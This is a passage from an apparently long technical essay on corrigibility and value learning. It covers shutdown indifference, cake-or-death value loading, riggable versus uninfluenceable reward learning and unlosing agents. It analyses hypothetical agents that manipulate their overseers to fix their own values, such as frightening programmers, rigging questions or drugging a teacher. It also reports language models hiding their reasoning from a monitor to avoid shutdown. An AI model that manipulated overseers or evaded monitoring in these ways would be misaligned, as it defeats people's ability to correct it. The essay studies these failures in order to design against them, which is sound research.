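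Hudson proposes letting the agent refuse any update without penalty, so a detour to the button is never worthwhile. The designers then score each action by the value it would have had if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal without reducing performance before the first request, provided that every other way of blocking updates has at least a small downside for the agent. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates. In an experiment with language models, a version of the method written into the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

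The score for refusing plays the same role as Armstrong's *E(v | v→v)*, and it appears to let a bookmaker exploit the agent in the same way. The agent scores its actions as though it will refuse every update, so a bet that pays only if no update happens looks like a certain win. Hudson's performance guarantee applies only up to the request, so it doesn't cover the loss.

Others question whether designers should want complete indifference. A perfectly indifferent agent has no reason to warn anyone of a danger that shutting it down would prevent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage shutdown.

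An indifferent agent also has no reason to learn about its values. *Learning values versus indifference* contrasts it with an agent that is uncertain about its values. The uncertain agent wants to learn more about them and to protect the learning process, but it may also want to manipulate the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a way to remove the motive for manipulation without compensation. They reward the robot at the bar according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Nothing the robot does at the door can change that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. But the actual wristbands no longer control what the robot does, so taking away a customer's wristband won't stop it from serving them.

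## Value loading with one fixed utility function

When the concert robot's reward depends on what an identification check would have shown, its goal is the same at the door and at the bar, and only its information changes. In June 2014 a commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* asked, in effect, whether value loading ever requires more than a fixed goal and changing information. The commenter was apparently Dai, who asked Armstrong much the same question in August.

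The comment compared an agent that changes its utility function in response to evidence with a UDT agent whose utility function never changes. The UDT agent's function covers every possible universe and can rank the same outcomes differently in each. It prefers more cakes in a universe where the programmer says "I want cake", and more deaths in a universe where the programmer says "I want death". The question in the comment was whether the two agents differed at all.

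Armstrong replied that one could treat every value-loading agent he had considered as equivalent to a UDT agent, at least if it passed the naive cake-or-death problem, but he wasn't sure that this was useful. Designers want an agent that conserves expected moral evidence and doesn't manipulate its own moral changes, and he said that UDT agents don't naturally have these properties. For example, the child who takes the cookie without asking is a sound UDT agent.

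The commenter answered that some natural UDT agents have these properties. Suppose an agent values eating cookies in universes where its creator wants it to eat them, and values not eating them in the others. The commenter set aside how to define "creator wants" and saw no reason for this agent to manipulate its values or avoid asking about cookies, and therefore no reason to develop a new framework.

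These positions are compatible. Armstrong argued that being a UDT agent doesn't make something a good learner of values, and the commenter argued that a UDT agent can be one. Armstrong had good reason to leave out machines that fail the naive problem, because such a machine scores a future cake by its current values. Its score for the same history therefore changes as it learns, whereas a UDT agent gives each history one score.

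### Building the agent

The updateless value loader has four parts.

- Worlds: a world settles everything except the machine's own choices, including what its makers want, which tasks are easy, and what people would say if it asked them.
- A value map: this is P(C(u) | w), as in the ordinary value-loading formula.
- Messages: these are the answers and remarks that the machine might observe.
- A policy: this specifies what the machine does at the start and after each message.

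The machine chooses the policy *f* that maximises

EU(f) = Σ_w P(w) × [ Σ_u P(C(u) | w) × u(w, f) ]

where *u(w, f)* is the utility, according to *u*, of what happens in world *w* if the machine follows *f*. The probabilities *P(w)* are its original ones.

In the version of cake-or-death where the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, there are two equally likely worlds. If the agent's makers answer honestly, the policies worth considering score as follows.

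| Policy | Makers want cake | Makers want death | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake without asking | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cause three deaths without asking | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do as they say | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ask, then do the opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the machine asks and is told "cake", its values don't change. The answer only determines which part of its policy the machine carries out.

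A reader of *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, Armstrong's post on the third problem, suggested a more everyday version of the same construction. In it, the machine is sure that yummy things are good and icky things are bad, but unsure whether cake is yummy or icky. The machine would then be learning a fact about cake when its values seemed to change. Armstrong told another reader of the post that value-loading AIs follow "a dynamic construct" instead of a utility function. That description fits the naive value changer well, but not this machine, which has a fixed utility function.

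### The third problem again

In the third cake-or-death problem, the machine can try once to make a cake or cause a death. It doesn't know which task is right or which is hard, and the hard task succeeds only one time in ten. If the speaker truthfully says, in every world, whether the right task is the hard one or the easy one, the best result the updateless value loader can achieve depends on what it learns before it acts.

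| What the machine learns | Possible policies | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.275 |
| Whether the right task is hard or easy | 4 | 0.275 |
| Which task is easy | 4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 16 | 0.55 |

The speaker's message doesn't help the machine choose which task to attempt unless the machine can also tell which task is hard. If it can't, its expected utility is 0.275 whether or not it uses the message.

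If the machine knows only which task is easy, it attempts that task, which is the right one half the time, so its expected utility is 0.5. If it also has the message, it can work out which task is right and attempt that one. It then gets 1 in the half of worlds where the right task is easy and 0.1 in the half where it is hard, for an average of 0.55. The gain of 0.05 comes entirely from the worlds where the right task is hard, because there the machine would otherwise have attempted the wrong one.

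Listening can never lower the best score a machine can achieve, because a machine that listens can still follow any policy that ignores what it hears. This assumes that listening uses no resources, that nobody penalises the machine for it, and that the utility function gives the same results the same score whether or not the machine listened. The cookie child's values violate the last assumption, because she values the same cookie less once she has asked and been refused.

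Armstrong's original machine wanted to silence the speaker because it foresaw that he would say "hard". Suppose the updateless value loader also gets a reliable hint that he will say this. It gets the hint only in worlds where the right task is hard. Killing the speaker wouldn't make the right task easier in those worlds, so the machine can get at most 0.1 there whether it hears him or not. One of Armstrong's readers reasoned in the same way about praise and blame. If an AI confidently predicts that someone will call an action "bad", the prediction is already evidence that it shouldn't take that action.

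### Which part does the work

Unlike the naive value changer, the updateless value loader has a fixed utility function that contains a value map, and it doesn't update its beliefs. Either difference could explain why it handles these problems well, so it helps to change one at a time.

Suppose the machine keeps its value map but updates its beliefs in the ordinary way. If it learns that cake is easy and then hears that the right task is hard, the only one of the four worlds that fits is the one where death is right and hard, so it attempts death. Each of the other three combinations also leaves a single world, and in each the machine attempts the right task. These four actions are the same as those in the best of the 16 policies. Before the speaker says anything, the updating machine also expects 0.55 from listening and 0.5 from not listening, so it listens.

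Updating and not updating always lead to the same actions, apart from ties, when an agent remembers what it has heard and what it gets in one world doesn't depend on what it would have done in another. This machine meets both conditions, which explains the agreement. Dewey had already written down a rule in *Value loading* that weights each world by its probability given the evidence so far, so it describes an updating agent with a value map.

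The two machines do calculate expected utility differently. If the right task turns out to be hard, the updating machine's expected utility falls from 0.55 to 0.1, while the UDT machine still evaluates complete policies and scores its own at 0.55. Armstrong worried about this kind of bad news, but the updating machine has no way to gain by avoiding it.

Refusing to update does not by itself fix a machine that has no value map. Its utility function might give half a unit to every cake and every death, whatever its makers want. In the version with one cake or three deaths, it would then cause three deaths even after hearing "cake". If its makers' messages replaced its utility function instead, it would be a naive value changer that doesn't update its beliefs, and it would still avoid asking.

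The reader in the June thread who wanted an agent with beliefs about what is valuable was in effect proposing the updating version, though without mentioning UDT. The reader complained that Armstrong had replaced a well-understood method with something ad hoc. That complaint seems right for the cake-or-death problems. But it is an equally good objection to the idea that such problems require UDT, because an ordinary Bayesian with the right value map solves all three.

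### Saying and wanting

The two comments, both apparently by Dai, use different conditions. The agent in the first prefers cake where the programmer *says* he wants cake, while the agent in the second prefers cookies where its creator *wants* it to eat them. The difference doesn't matter while people answer honestly and the machine doesn't interfere with them, but it does if the machine can frighten the programmer into saying "death" without losing anything itself.

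| Policy | Score if what he wants is right | Score if what he says is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then do as he says | 2 | 2 |
| Frighten him into saying "death", then cause three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |

If the value map depends on what he says, the machine frightens him, and would give up as much as one unit to do so. It follows UDT exactly, with a single fixed utility function, and because it is dynamically consistent, it won't abandon the plan later. *Learning values versus indifference* describes the same incentive in a machine that counts deaths only if the human answers "death", and so tries to bring about that answer. This supports Armstrong's side of the June exchange, because nothing in UDT favours one map over the other.

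The condition can be out of the machine's reach and still be a bad one. In *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, Armstrong imagines a rule on which stealing cookies is wrong if and only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars. Expected utility theory permits this rule, though he says it violates what values should be. No sensible designer would want the rule even if it referred to last year's pulsars, which no machine could tamper with.

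The map also has to specify whose wants count and at what time. Referring to wants alone is not enough, because a machine that can frighten its programmer may also be able to persuade him, or alter his brain, until he really does want deaths.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem of timing with an envelope. Suppose a new agent is instructed to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in the envelope. If someone wrote the note an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it says. If the note will be written in an hour's time, the agent can write it itself. But the instructions can safely refer to what somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the real one would have said.

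### What a young AI can be pointed at

The commenter had set aside how to define "creator wants", which another participant in the June thread argued is the hard part for an early AI. A machine can safely look for its true utility function only if it believes its actions can't affect whatever its designers have defined as that function. Only a very mature AI would have a safe definition of this kind. For a young AI, the participant thought, designers would have to make do with an input field that the programmers control.

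The machine can affect that field and slightly more abstract things, such as the programmers' current intentions. The programmers will want it to accept corrections while they are still building it, when nobody can formally state how a correction is evidence about something that neither the programmers nor the machine can influence. The participant saw Armstrong's indifference as a way to give a machine with an easily described input field some of the good behaviour of a machine with the proper definition.

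This argument is about the order of engineering work. Designers may need a safe machine before they know how to write the map. That doesn't show that an updateless value loader with a good map would misbehave, and the designers of an updating agent with the same map would face the same difficulty.

The participant described the trouble as a condition that lies in the AI's "decision-theoretic future". When asked what that meant, someone in *Proper value learning through indifference* said it includes everything that logically depends on the output of the AI's decision function. The ordinary future includes only what the AI can cause.

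For a UDT agent, the decision-theoretic future can include events that have already happened. Suppose a programmer who wants cake writes a machine's orders on a note and puts it in an envelope an hour before switching the machine on, and can predict how the machine will respond. The machine's value map depends on what the note says. One possible policy is to poison the whole street if the note says "cake" and to cause three deaths if it says "death". The programmer foresees this and writes "death" as the lesser evil. The machine never has to carry out its threat to poison the street, and it scores 3 instead of the 1 it would have got by baking a cake.

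An updating machine would open the envelope, read "cake" and bake one. Refusing to update leads to a worse result here, because the contents of the envelope depend on what the machine would do after reading something else. If the map instead refers to what the programmer wanted, the three deaths score nothing, which removes the incentive.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

People's intuitions about what counts as learning are a poor guide to which procedures a machine can manipulate. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the paper by Armstrong, Leike and others on learning a reward function, gives the example of an AI that wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It could ask a guard at random and accept the answer, or it could work out which guard is truthful and ask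 him once it is certain.

The AI can manipulate the careful procedure, even though it sounds better than the careless one. Suppose deaths are easier to produce than cakes, and the AI is almost certain that the red guard is truthful and expects him to say "cake". The AI can avoid ever becoming certain, or it can take control of him and force him to say "death" before it becomes certain. The careless procedure often gives the wrong answer, but the AI learns a fact that it can't change. To fix the careful procedure, the post suggests defining the right answer as what the truthful guard would have said if the AI had asked him immediately.

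Armstrong and colleagues describe any such procedure by P(R | h), the probability that *R* is the correct reward function given *h*, the complete history of what the agent has done and observed. The agent scores each history by

R*(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

and picks the policy with the highest expected *R\**. Since *R\** is a single fixed function, an agent with any learning process of this kind, good or bad, maximises a fixed function of histories. This makes Armstrong's equivalence of 2014 precise, and it also bears out his doubt about its usefulness, because nobody can tell from *R\** whether the agent is manipulating its values.

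The child who chooses her career by choosing which parent to ask has an *R\** of 10 for any history in which a parent says "banker" and 1 for any in which a parent says "doctor". Another child might never learn any values, but assign a fixed utility of 10 to hearing "banker" and 1 to hearing "doctor". The two children have the same *R\** and behave identically. The only reason to object to the first child's behaviour is the claim that she is learning something.

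A learning process is uninfluenceable if some value map produces it:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here *μ* is an environment, a complete rule for what the agent will observe after anything it might do. It includes the answers to questions the agent never asks, but not the agent's own actions. An updating agent with a value map over environments therefore learns in exactly this way. Such a map can depend on what the programmer would say if asked freely, because that is a fact about the environment, but generally not on what he actually says, because that also depends on what the agent does to him.

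A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. At any point in its history, the sum

Σ_h P(h | π) × [ Σ_R P(R | h) × R ]

must be the same for every policy *π* it might follow from then on. Every uninfluenceable process passes this test. By conservation of expected evidence, averaging *P(μ | h)* over the histories that a policy might produce gives back *P(μ)*. The sum then reduces to the value map weighted by *P(μ)*, and the policy drops out.

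The reverse doesn't hold in general. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong 2016) lists five things an AI could do without shifting its expected values. It could ask nothing, ask casually, ask emphatically, build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or build a robot that works out what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. In a comment on it, Ryan Carey noted that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already given roughly this condition, that expected values don't shift, the name Weak Desire Reflection.

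The last robot can be well worth building. Suppose the makers are equally likely to say "cake" or "death", but whichever they would say is the hard task. If whatever they say counts as right, asking honestly is worth 0.1 and reversing their answers is worth 1. Cake has a 0.5 chance of being declared right whether the robot asks honestly or reverses the answers. If the value map instead refers to what the makers wanted before the robot reached them, reversing their answers gains nothing.

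Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined on a large enough set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and therefore leads to the same best behaviour. For the child whose parents answer independently, the counterpart makes the correct reward function 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function if both parents would say "banker". The weights are swapped if both would say "doctor", and each function gets half weight if they would disagree. When her mother says "banker", her father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average reward function is exactly the banker function.

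The repair is mathematically complete, but the resulting values don't match any advice a parent would recognise, since they make being a doctor positively bad in a world where both parents favour banking. *Learning and manipulating learning* adds that the set of environments may have to include "impossible" ones. For the chess player who swaps the rewards and loses on purpose, the set would need environments where the coin lands differently depending on whether she makes the swap. A designer whose process is merely unriggable can therefore take little reassurance from the theorem, because the equivalent value map may be one that nobody would have chosen.

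### Losing by every measure

Riggable learners can make choices that are worse by every reward function they are considering. In the paper's definition, one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, by all of those functions, every result it might produce is worse than every result the other might produce. The child who accepts a penalty of one unit to ask her mother sacrifices reward in this way. An unriggable learner that maximises its expected reward never does. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, for any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions, without otherwise changing the process, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

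The researchers tested this on a grid of twelve squares. An agent starts next to its father, with its mother two squares away in the other direction. Money on one side is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope on the other is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The standard learner gives each reward function half weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the career that parent recommends. The counterfactual learner treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asks her. The researchers trained both by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation.

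| What the parents will say | What the standard learner does | Standard learner's own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
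| Sure to agree, even odds | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard learner walks to its mother and back to hear something it could already predict. Going straight to the money would have given it 0.4 more utility under both the banker function and the doctor function. In the second case, it behaves like the machine in the sophisticated cake-or-death problem and avoids a question because it can predict the answer.

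The third case is weaker evidence. The standard learner does badly there only because the researchers stipulated that the mother is right. A grid this small also illustrates the theorems without showing how often larger systems would fail in the same ways. Still, both learners update their beliefs and use the same training method, and they differ only in what makes a reward function correct.

A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* doubted that uninfluenceable learning gives designers what they want. An agent could be certain from the start that its reward should be the amount its human teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change that certainty, so its learning is uninfluenceable, yet it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The objection is sound because uninfluenceable learning stops the agent from choosing its values but doesn't protect people whose states of mind those values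 refer to. The reader suggested adding constraints that model the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment.

Making a learning process uninfluenceable also limits its flexibility. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable one must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". The participant in the June thread expected that early AI builders would be unable to do this. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable, yet easier to specify and to modify while running.

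## Unlosing agents

Armstrong proposed unlosing agents in two LessWrong posts in mid-2014. The designers give the agent whatever preferences they have, even if some comparisons are missing and others are circular, and add one rule, "don't lose pointlessly". The agent remembers its past choices and refuses any new choice that, combined with them, would produce a pointless loss. It can start with much less than an uninfluenceable value loader, whose designers have to write its value map before they switch it on.

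Armstrong said the theorem behind expected utility shows only that an agent that never loses pointlessly makes the decisions some utility function would recommend. The agent doesn't need to have that function in advance. He thought many people misread the theorem to mean that an agent without a utility function will lose pointlessly. The taxi traveller with circular preferences, for instance, could avoid such a loss by stopping in San Jose after two taxis, or by noticing the circle at the outset and never leaving San Francisco.

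Where the agent ends up depends on where she happened to begin, which may seem absurd. Armstrong replied that writing down a utility function for people is just as arbitrary. Human preferences contain many cycles, and turning them into a utility function requires breaking each cycle by appealing to something outside the preferences, such as a passing mood.

### The existence proof

Some readers doubted that an unlosing agent could exist. In August 2014 Armstrong responded with a model of one, but said it wasn't a method for building such an agent. The model has three parts.

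- *D* is the set of all decisions the agent has made so far.
- *U* is the set of all utility functions compatible with those decisions. A function *u* is compatible if an agent maximising the expected value of *u* would have made the same decisions.
- *P* is the agent's own view of which outcomes are better than which. It may be incomplete or circular, or violate independence.

When a new decision comes up, the agent goes through four steps.

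1. It finds the options that would leave at least one function in *U*. There is always such an option, because any *u* still in *U* recommends something, and doing what *u* recommends keeps *u* in the set.
2. Among those options, it picks the one that conflicts least with *P*, for instance the one that requires the least repair to its circles.
3. It acts, adds the decision to *D*, removes from *U* every function that would have chosen differently, and revises *P* to match.
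4. It waits for the next decision and starts again.

*U* begins with infinitely many functions and never becomes empty. So at any moment, the agent has behaved exactly like a maximiser of some *u* in *U*, and has suffered no pointless loss as measured by that *u*.

Suppose the traveller's *U* contains only functions that add the value of the city she ends up in to the dollars she has left, and she treats each taxi as the last one on offer. Paying $50 to reach Oakland removes every function that puts Oakland less than $50 above San Francisco, and paying another $50 to reach San Jose removes every function that puts San Jose less than $50 above Oakland. The remaining functions all put San Jose at least $100 above San Francisco. She would take the third taxi only if she valued San Francisco $50 more than San Jose, so she doesn't take it.

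The rule against pointless loss does nothing until somebody decides which utility functions are sensible enough to include in *U* at the start. Armstrong suggested leaving out "really stupid utilities", such as one that values losing money to people called Rob at a certain second on alternate Wednesdays, and he called this an implementation detail. But if *U* includes a function that values taxi rides for their own sake, the traveller can travel in circles all day without emptying *U*. A reader of Armstrong's first post had similarly argued that some people might really like the taxis, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they are losing.

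The traveller has also gone from San Francisco to San Jose and now has $100 less, although one of her initial preferences was for San Francisco over San Jose. The result is good according to every function left in *U*, but only because *U* no longer contains the functions that ranked San Francisco above San Jose.

### Becoming a maximiser

Each decision removes functions from *U*, so the agent's behaviour increasingly resembles that of an expected utility maximiser. Armstrong suggested thinking of a maximiser as an unlosing agent that has already faced every imaginable choice between every possible lottery. If the two avoid losses equally well, the choice between them has to rest on practical considerations. An unlosing agent is slower because it must store its past decisions and may have to review them. Armstrong expected small changes to its design to affect its behaviour less than they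 would a maximiser's, and thought it would be easier to predict than a maximiser whose utility function was hard to understand. Its designers can also put off the difficult work that a maximiser's designers must do at the start. Armstrong offered no tests of these claims, but being able to postpone that work is the design's main attraction if a good utility function would be very complicated.

He later found agents that don't turn into maximisers even when they can rewrite themselves. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, an agent has three actions, which produce 0, 5 and 10 units of something, and wants the expected amount to be between 4 and 6. One action, picked at random, is unavailable, and the agent chooses from the other two. If it takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, it averages exactly 5. These choices are circular, and every policy that isn't circular averages at most about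 3.3 or at least about 6.7. So not all agents tend to become maximisers. The unlosing agent does because step 1 never allows *U* to become empty.

### Looking ahead

Armstrong also described an unlosing agent that adjusts its values to the choices it expects to face as well as those it has made. His example is Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $5 and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill *N* people, where *N* is too large to write out. He is almost certainly lying. But if the chance that he is telling the truth is greater than 1/*N*, a machine that adds up lives expects to lose more than one life by refusing, so it pays.

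Armstrong thought that a machine facing *N* separate threats of this kind should pay every time, because over so many cases the results would be close to the average. If it will face only a few thousand, it can safely expect them all to be lies. A forward-looking unlosing agent can pay when it expects *N* threats and refuse every mugger when it expects only a few thousand. Armstrong noted that a maximiser would do the same if its utility function were bounded in worlds with few muggings and unbounded in worlds with a high risk of *N* or more.

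Readers objected that nobody could pay *N* times without running out of money, and that a bounded utility function deals with the mugger more simply. One added that no agent can maximise an unbounded utility function, because some gambles then have infinite expected utility and the agent can't compare them. These are good objections to the example. Looking ahead mattered more in a much smaller case.

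### Two upgrades for two dollars

A commenter on the August post, with the username Unnamed, imagined an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by at least $1. Someone offers it three arrangements.

- Option 1: it receives A, B or C at random.
- Option 2: it receives one of them at random, then has two chances to pay $1 for an upgrade, from A to C, from C to B or from B to A.
- Option 3: it pays $2 and receives one of them at random.

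For any ordinary maximiser, option 2 is at least as good as option 1, because the maximiser can decline the upgrades. Option 1 is in turn better than option 3. Suppose the maximiser values A at $4, B at $2 and C at nothing. Option 1 is then worth $2 on average, and option 3 is worth nothing. Under option 2, the maximiser keeps A if it gets it, pays $1 to turn B into A, and pays $2 to turn C into A, for an average of (4 + 3 + 2) / 3 = $3.

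The unlosing agent buys both upgrades wherever it starts.

| First item | After one upgrade | After two upgrades | Money | A ranking that fits these choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | −$2 | B, then C, then A |
| B | A | C | −$2 | C, then A, then B |
| C | B | A | −$2 | A, then B, then C |

The agent ends up with a random item and $2 less, which is option 3. A third upgrade would complete the cycle, and the agent would refuse it. In each row, some utility function fits everything the agent has done, so the existence proof holds, but no single function fits all three rows. The agent remembers only the row that happened, and the waste is visible only when one compares all three.

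A UDT agent does make that comparison, because it scores complete policies using its original beliefs. It would never choose to buy two upgrades in every row, whichever of the three rankings its utility function contained.

Armstrong replied that this isn't technically a Dutch book, a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss. He pointed out that the agent would choose option 1 over option 3 if offered the choice, since all three rankings favour option 1. He thought the example showed that some ways of breaking a circle are better than others and was a good argument for breaking them early. A forward-looking agent could settle on one of the three rankings before it receives anything.

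AlexMennen granted the point about Dutch books but said that the agent had still chosen one lottery over a strictly better one, and that if it broke its circular preferences at the beginning, it would satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and be an ordinary maximiser. Armstrong had already asked whether an agent must satisfy the axioms for every possible decision or only for the decisions it actually faces. An agent that looks ahead needs to break only the circles that its coming choices involve and can leave its other preferences as they are, so AlexMennen's conclusion is too broad. Within the choices it foresees, though, the agent behaves like a maximiser, and its record of past decisions no longer matters much.

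### The independence objection

AlexMennen's other objection is that an agent can violate independence without having circular preferences. Suppose an agent might end up with either of two utility functions, one that ranks cake above pie and one that ranks pie above cake. It might have to choose between cake and pie, or between a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of cake and one with a 50% chance of pie, where a losing ticket gets nothing. If it would use the first function to choose between the desserts and the second to choose between the tickets, it violates independence.

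The agent can't lose money on this directly, because it remembers buying the pie ticket and so won't pay for cake. But it can lose in the same way as with the two upgrades. Suppose it has a one-third chance of facing the plain choice, where it starts with pie, and a two-thirds chance of facing the tickets, where it starts with the cake ticket. In either case it pays $1 to swap. It has equal chances of cake, pie and nothing whether or not it swaps, but swapping leaves it $1 poorer.

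Armstrong answered by comparing the agent to a value loader, which might seem to switch between two utility functions but can also be described as having a single one that takes its programmer's words into account. That description works because the programmer's words ought to matter, whereas the agent has no reason to change its mind about pie based on whether it happened to be offered tickets or desserts. A machine described by a single function of this sort is also already very close to the updateless value loader, and Dai went on to compare the two.

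### Dai's question

In his first comment on the August post, Dai wrote that rationality should be about winning, not about avoiding the appearance of losing. An agent can avoid looking like it is losing just by being consistent, but to win it has to find the right utility function and maximise it. Dai doubted that an agent would find it by putting consistency with past choices above everything else. He wrote that inconsistency is a sign that something is wrong, but that consistency should come naturally from doing the right things and isn't worth pursuing for its own sake.

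People do try to justify what they have already done, and *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) models agents who adapt their preferences to do so. One of its examples is a senior leader of the Irish Republican Army who was asked in 1978 whether years of violence had been worth it. He replied that they had achieved virtually nothing, but that they couldn't give up and admit that their dead had died for nothing. An unlosing agent might continue a failed project for a similar reason, if the only functions left in *U* value the project highly.

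Armstrong answered that nobody yet knows the right utility function. Until an agent learns it, the agent can still make decisions and protect itself from exploitation. He expected the first AIs to be in that situation, and said he should perhaps have called his agents "unexploitable". He thought an agent with an adaptable utility function, such as a value loader, would need something like the unlosing design.

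Dai then asked about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The unlosing procedure and CEV each end with a utility function, and the two would match only by coincidence. Dai couldn't see why an AI that began with the first would hand control to the second. Armstrong replied that CEV isn't fixed either, because its result depends on how somebody first decides to extract people's preferences, measure their strength, and combine them. An unlosing agent could make some of these decisions itself, which would help if people are better at giving instructions for making them than at making them directly. Unnamed made the related point that an unlosing agent's own extrapolated volition isn't well defined, because the outcome depends on the path. Armstrong agreed, and said one could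 add criteria to make it unique.

Dai remained unconvinced that the unlosing design and value loading could work together, and asked for a proof of concept. Since value loading seemed compatible with UDT, he also asked what advantage a value loader built on the unlosing design would have over one built on UDT.

Armstrong suspected that Dai wanted to construct an ideal system and then find a way to apply it, whereas he was looking for tools that would make approximate, practical ideas less likely to cause trouble. He also replied that an unlosing agent's values don't have to begin as a collection of explicit utility functions. They could begin as some other kind of system that converges to utility functions as it receives more morally relevant data, and the unlosing procedure would protect it from exploitation along the way. But he thought a strict requirement to be unlosing might lock in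 some early decisions, so he preferred a "mainly unlosing" agent, an imperfect value loader with some unlosing characteristics, which might be safer. The exchange ended without Armstrong supplying the design Dai had asked for.

### An unlosing cake-or-death machine

The cake-or-death problem shows both the lock-in and the difficulty of avoiding it. Suppose the makers are away on Monday, and the machine has to choose between one cake and three deaths and chooses the deaths. On Tuesday the makers return, say "cake", and give it the same choice again.

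If *U* contains only functions that give cakes and deaths fixed values, then every function left in it after Monday ranks three deaths at least as high as one cake. Except in an exact tie, the machine has to cause three more deaths. Its makers can't correct it, because one early, unguided decision has determined its later choice.

Suppose *U* also contains functions with a value map, which favour cake in worlds where the makers want cake. Monday's choice fits such a function too, because three deaths had the higher expected utility while the makers' wishes were unknown. The machine can therefore bake on Tuesday. But an updateless value loader would have maximised that same function from the start. *U* may also contain a function that treats whatever the makers say as their wishes, even if the machine has frightened them into saying it. The designers can't rely on the machine's record to separate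 good maps from bad ones, so they have to express their preference between maps in *P*.

The unlosing rule doesn't make the machine ask questions either. If the makers had been available on Monday and the machine had ignored them, its behaviour would have fitted a utility function that values deaths, and it would have lost nothing by that function.

The same problem arises in reverse with the trader who swapped X and Y with the naive value changer for $1 each way. If the functions in *U* must give X and Y the same values on both days, the machine refuses the second swap, saving a dollar but ignoring its update. If the functions may value X more today and Y more tomorrow, both swaps are consistent with *U* and the trader earns $2. The more freely the functions in *U* can vary with events, the better the machine can learn, and the less the unlosing rule protects it. A mainly unlosing agent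 would presumably lie in between, though Armstrong didn't say where.

His answer to Dai does identify a real convenience, since designers can start work before they can write a utility function. But the machine may settle important questions by accident as a result. This doesn't matter where no answer is better than another. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) gives a rational account of coherent arbitrariness, in which people make a first judgement more or less at random and then keep later ones consistent with it. But that account assumes that people's preferences are incomplete, whereas Dai was worried about a case in which there is a right answer and the machine hasn't found it yet.

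### Gaps without circles

Armstrong's agents could begin with preferences that were incomplete, cyclic, or both. Later writers have mostly defended incomplete preferences. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, had already connected incomplete preferences with intransitive but rational choices.

A machine with a gap can lose by swapping a fresh cake for a pie, then the pie for a day-old cake. It prefers the fresh cake to the day-old one but can't compare either with the pie, so its preferences allow both swaps. Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems* under the name EJT, proposes that an agent shouldn't accept anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the machine refuses the day-old cake because it has already given up the fresh one. Thornley's rule, like Armstrong's, depends on the agent's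 past choices.

Refusing anything worse than what it gave up doesn't always protect the machine from loss. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it starts with the fresh cake or the pie. If it starts with the cake, it may swap it for the pie, and if it starts with the pie, it may swap it for the day-old cake. It makes only one swap either way, so it never accepts anything worse than what it gave up. But judged before the toss, these swaps replace an even chance of fresh cake or pie with an even chance of pie or day-old cake. The first gamble is better by stochastic dominance. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) examines this principle for agents of this kind. As with the two upgrades, the machine has to compare complete policies to notice the loss.

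*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes a sure loss that such an agent's preferences force on it from one that they merely permit, like the day-old cake. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent follows a plan that is acceptable now and that didn't rank below another such plan at an earlier point. An agent that applies the rule by backward induction, working out its last decision first, avoids both kinds of loss even under uncertainty. This holds even if the chance of an event depends on what the agent would do afterwards, as when a predictor fills boxes that the agent can see into.

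The easiest case is an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it regardless, which Petersen notes is roughly what AI researchers call updatelessness. Before the coin toss, such an agent can rule out the policy of making both swaps, choose any remaining policy, and follow it. So an updateless agent doesn't need a complete utility function if gaps are the only flaw in its preferences, although UDT as Dai stated it does require one.

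Petersen's results don't extend to the agent in Unnamed's example, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Petersen assumes that no cycle of preferences includes a strict preference, so that some complete and consistent ranking agrees with everything the agent prefers. No such ranking exists for this agent, so someone has to break the cycle before the agent can use the rule.

### Does the agent fill in its gaps?

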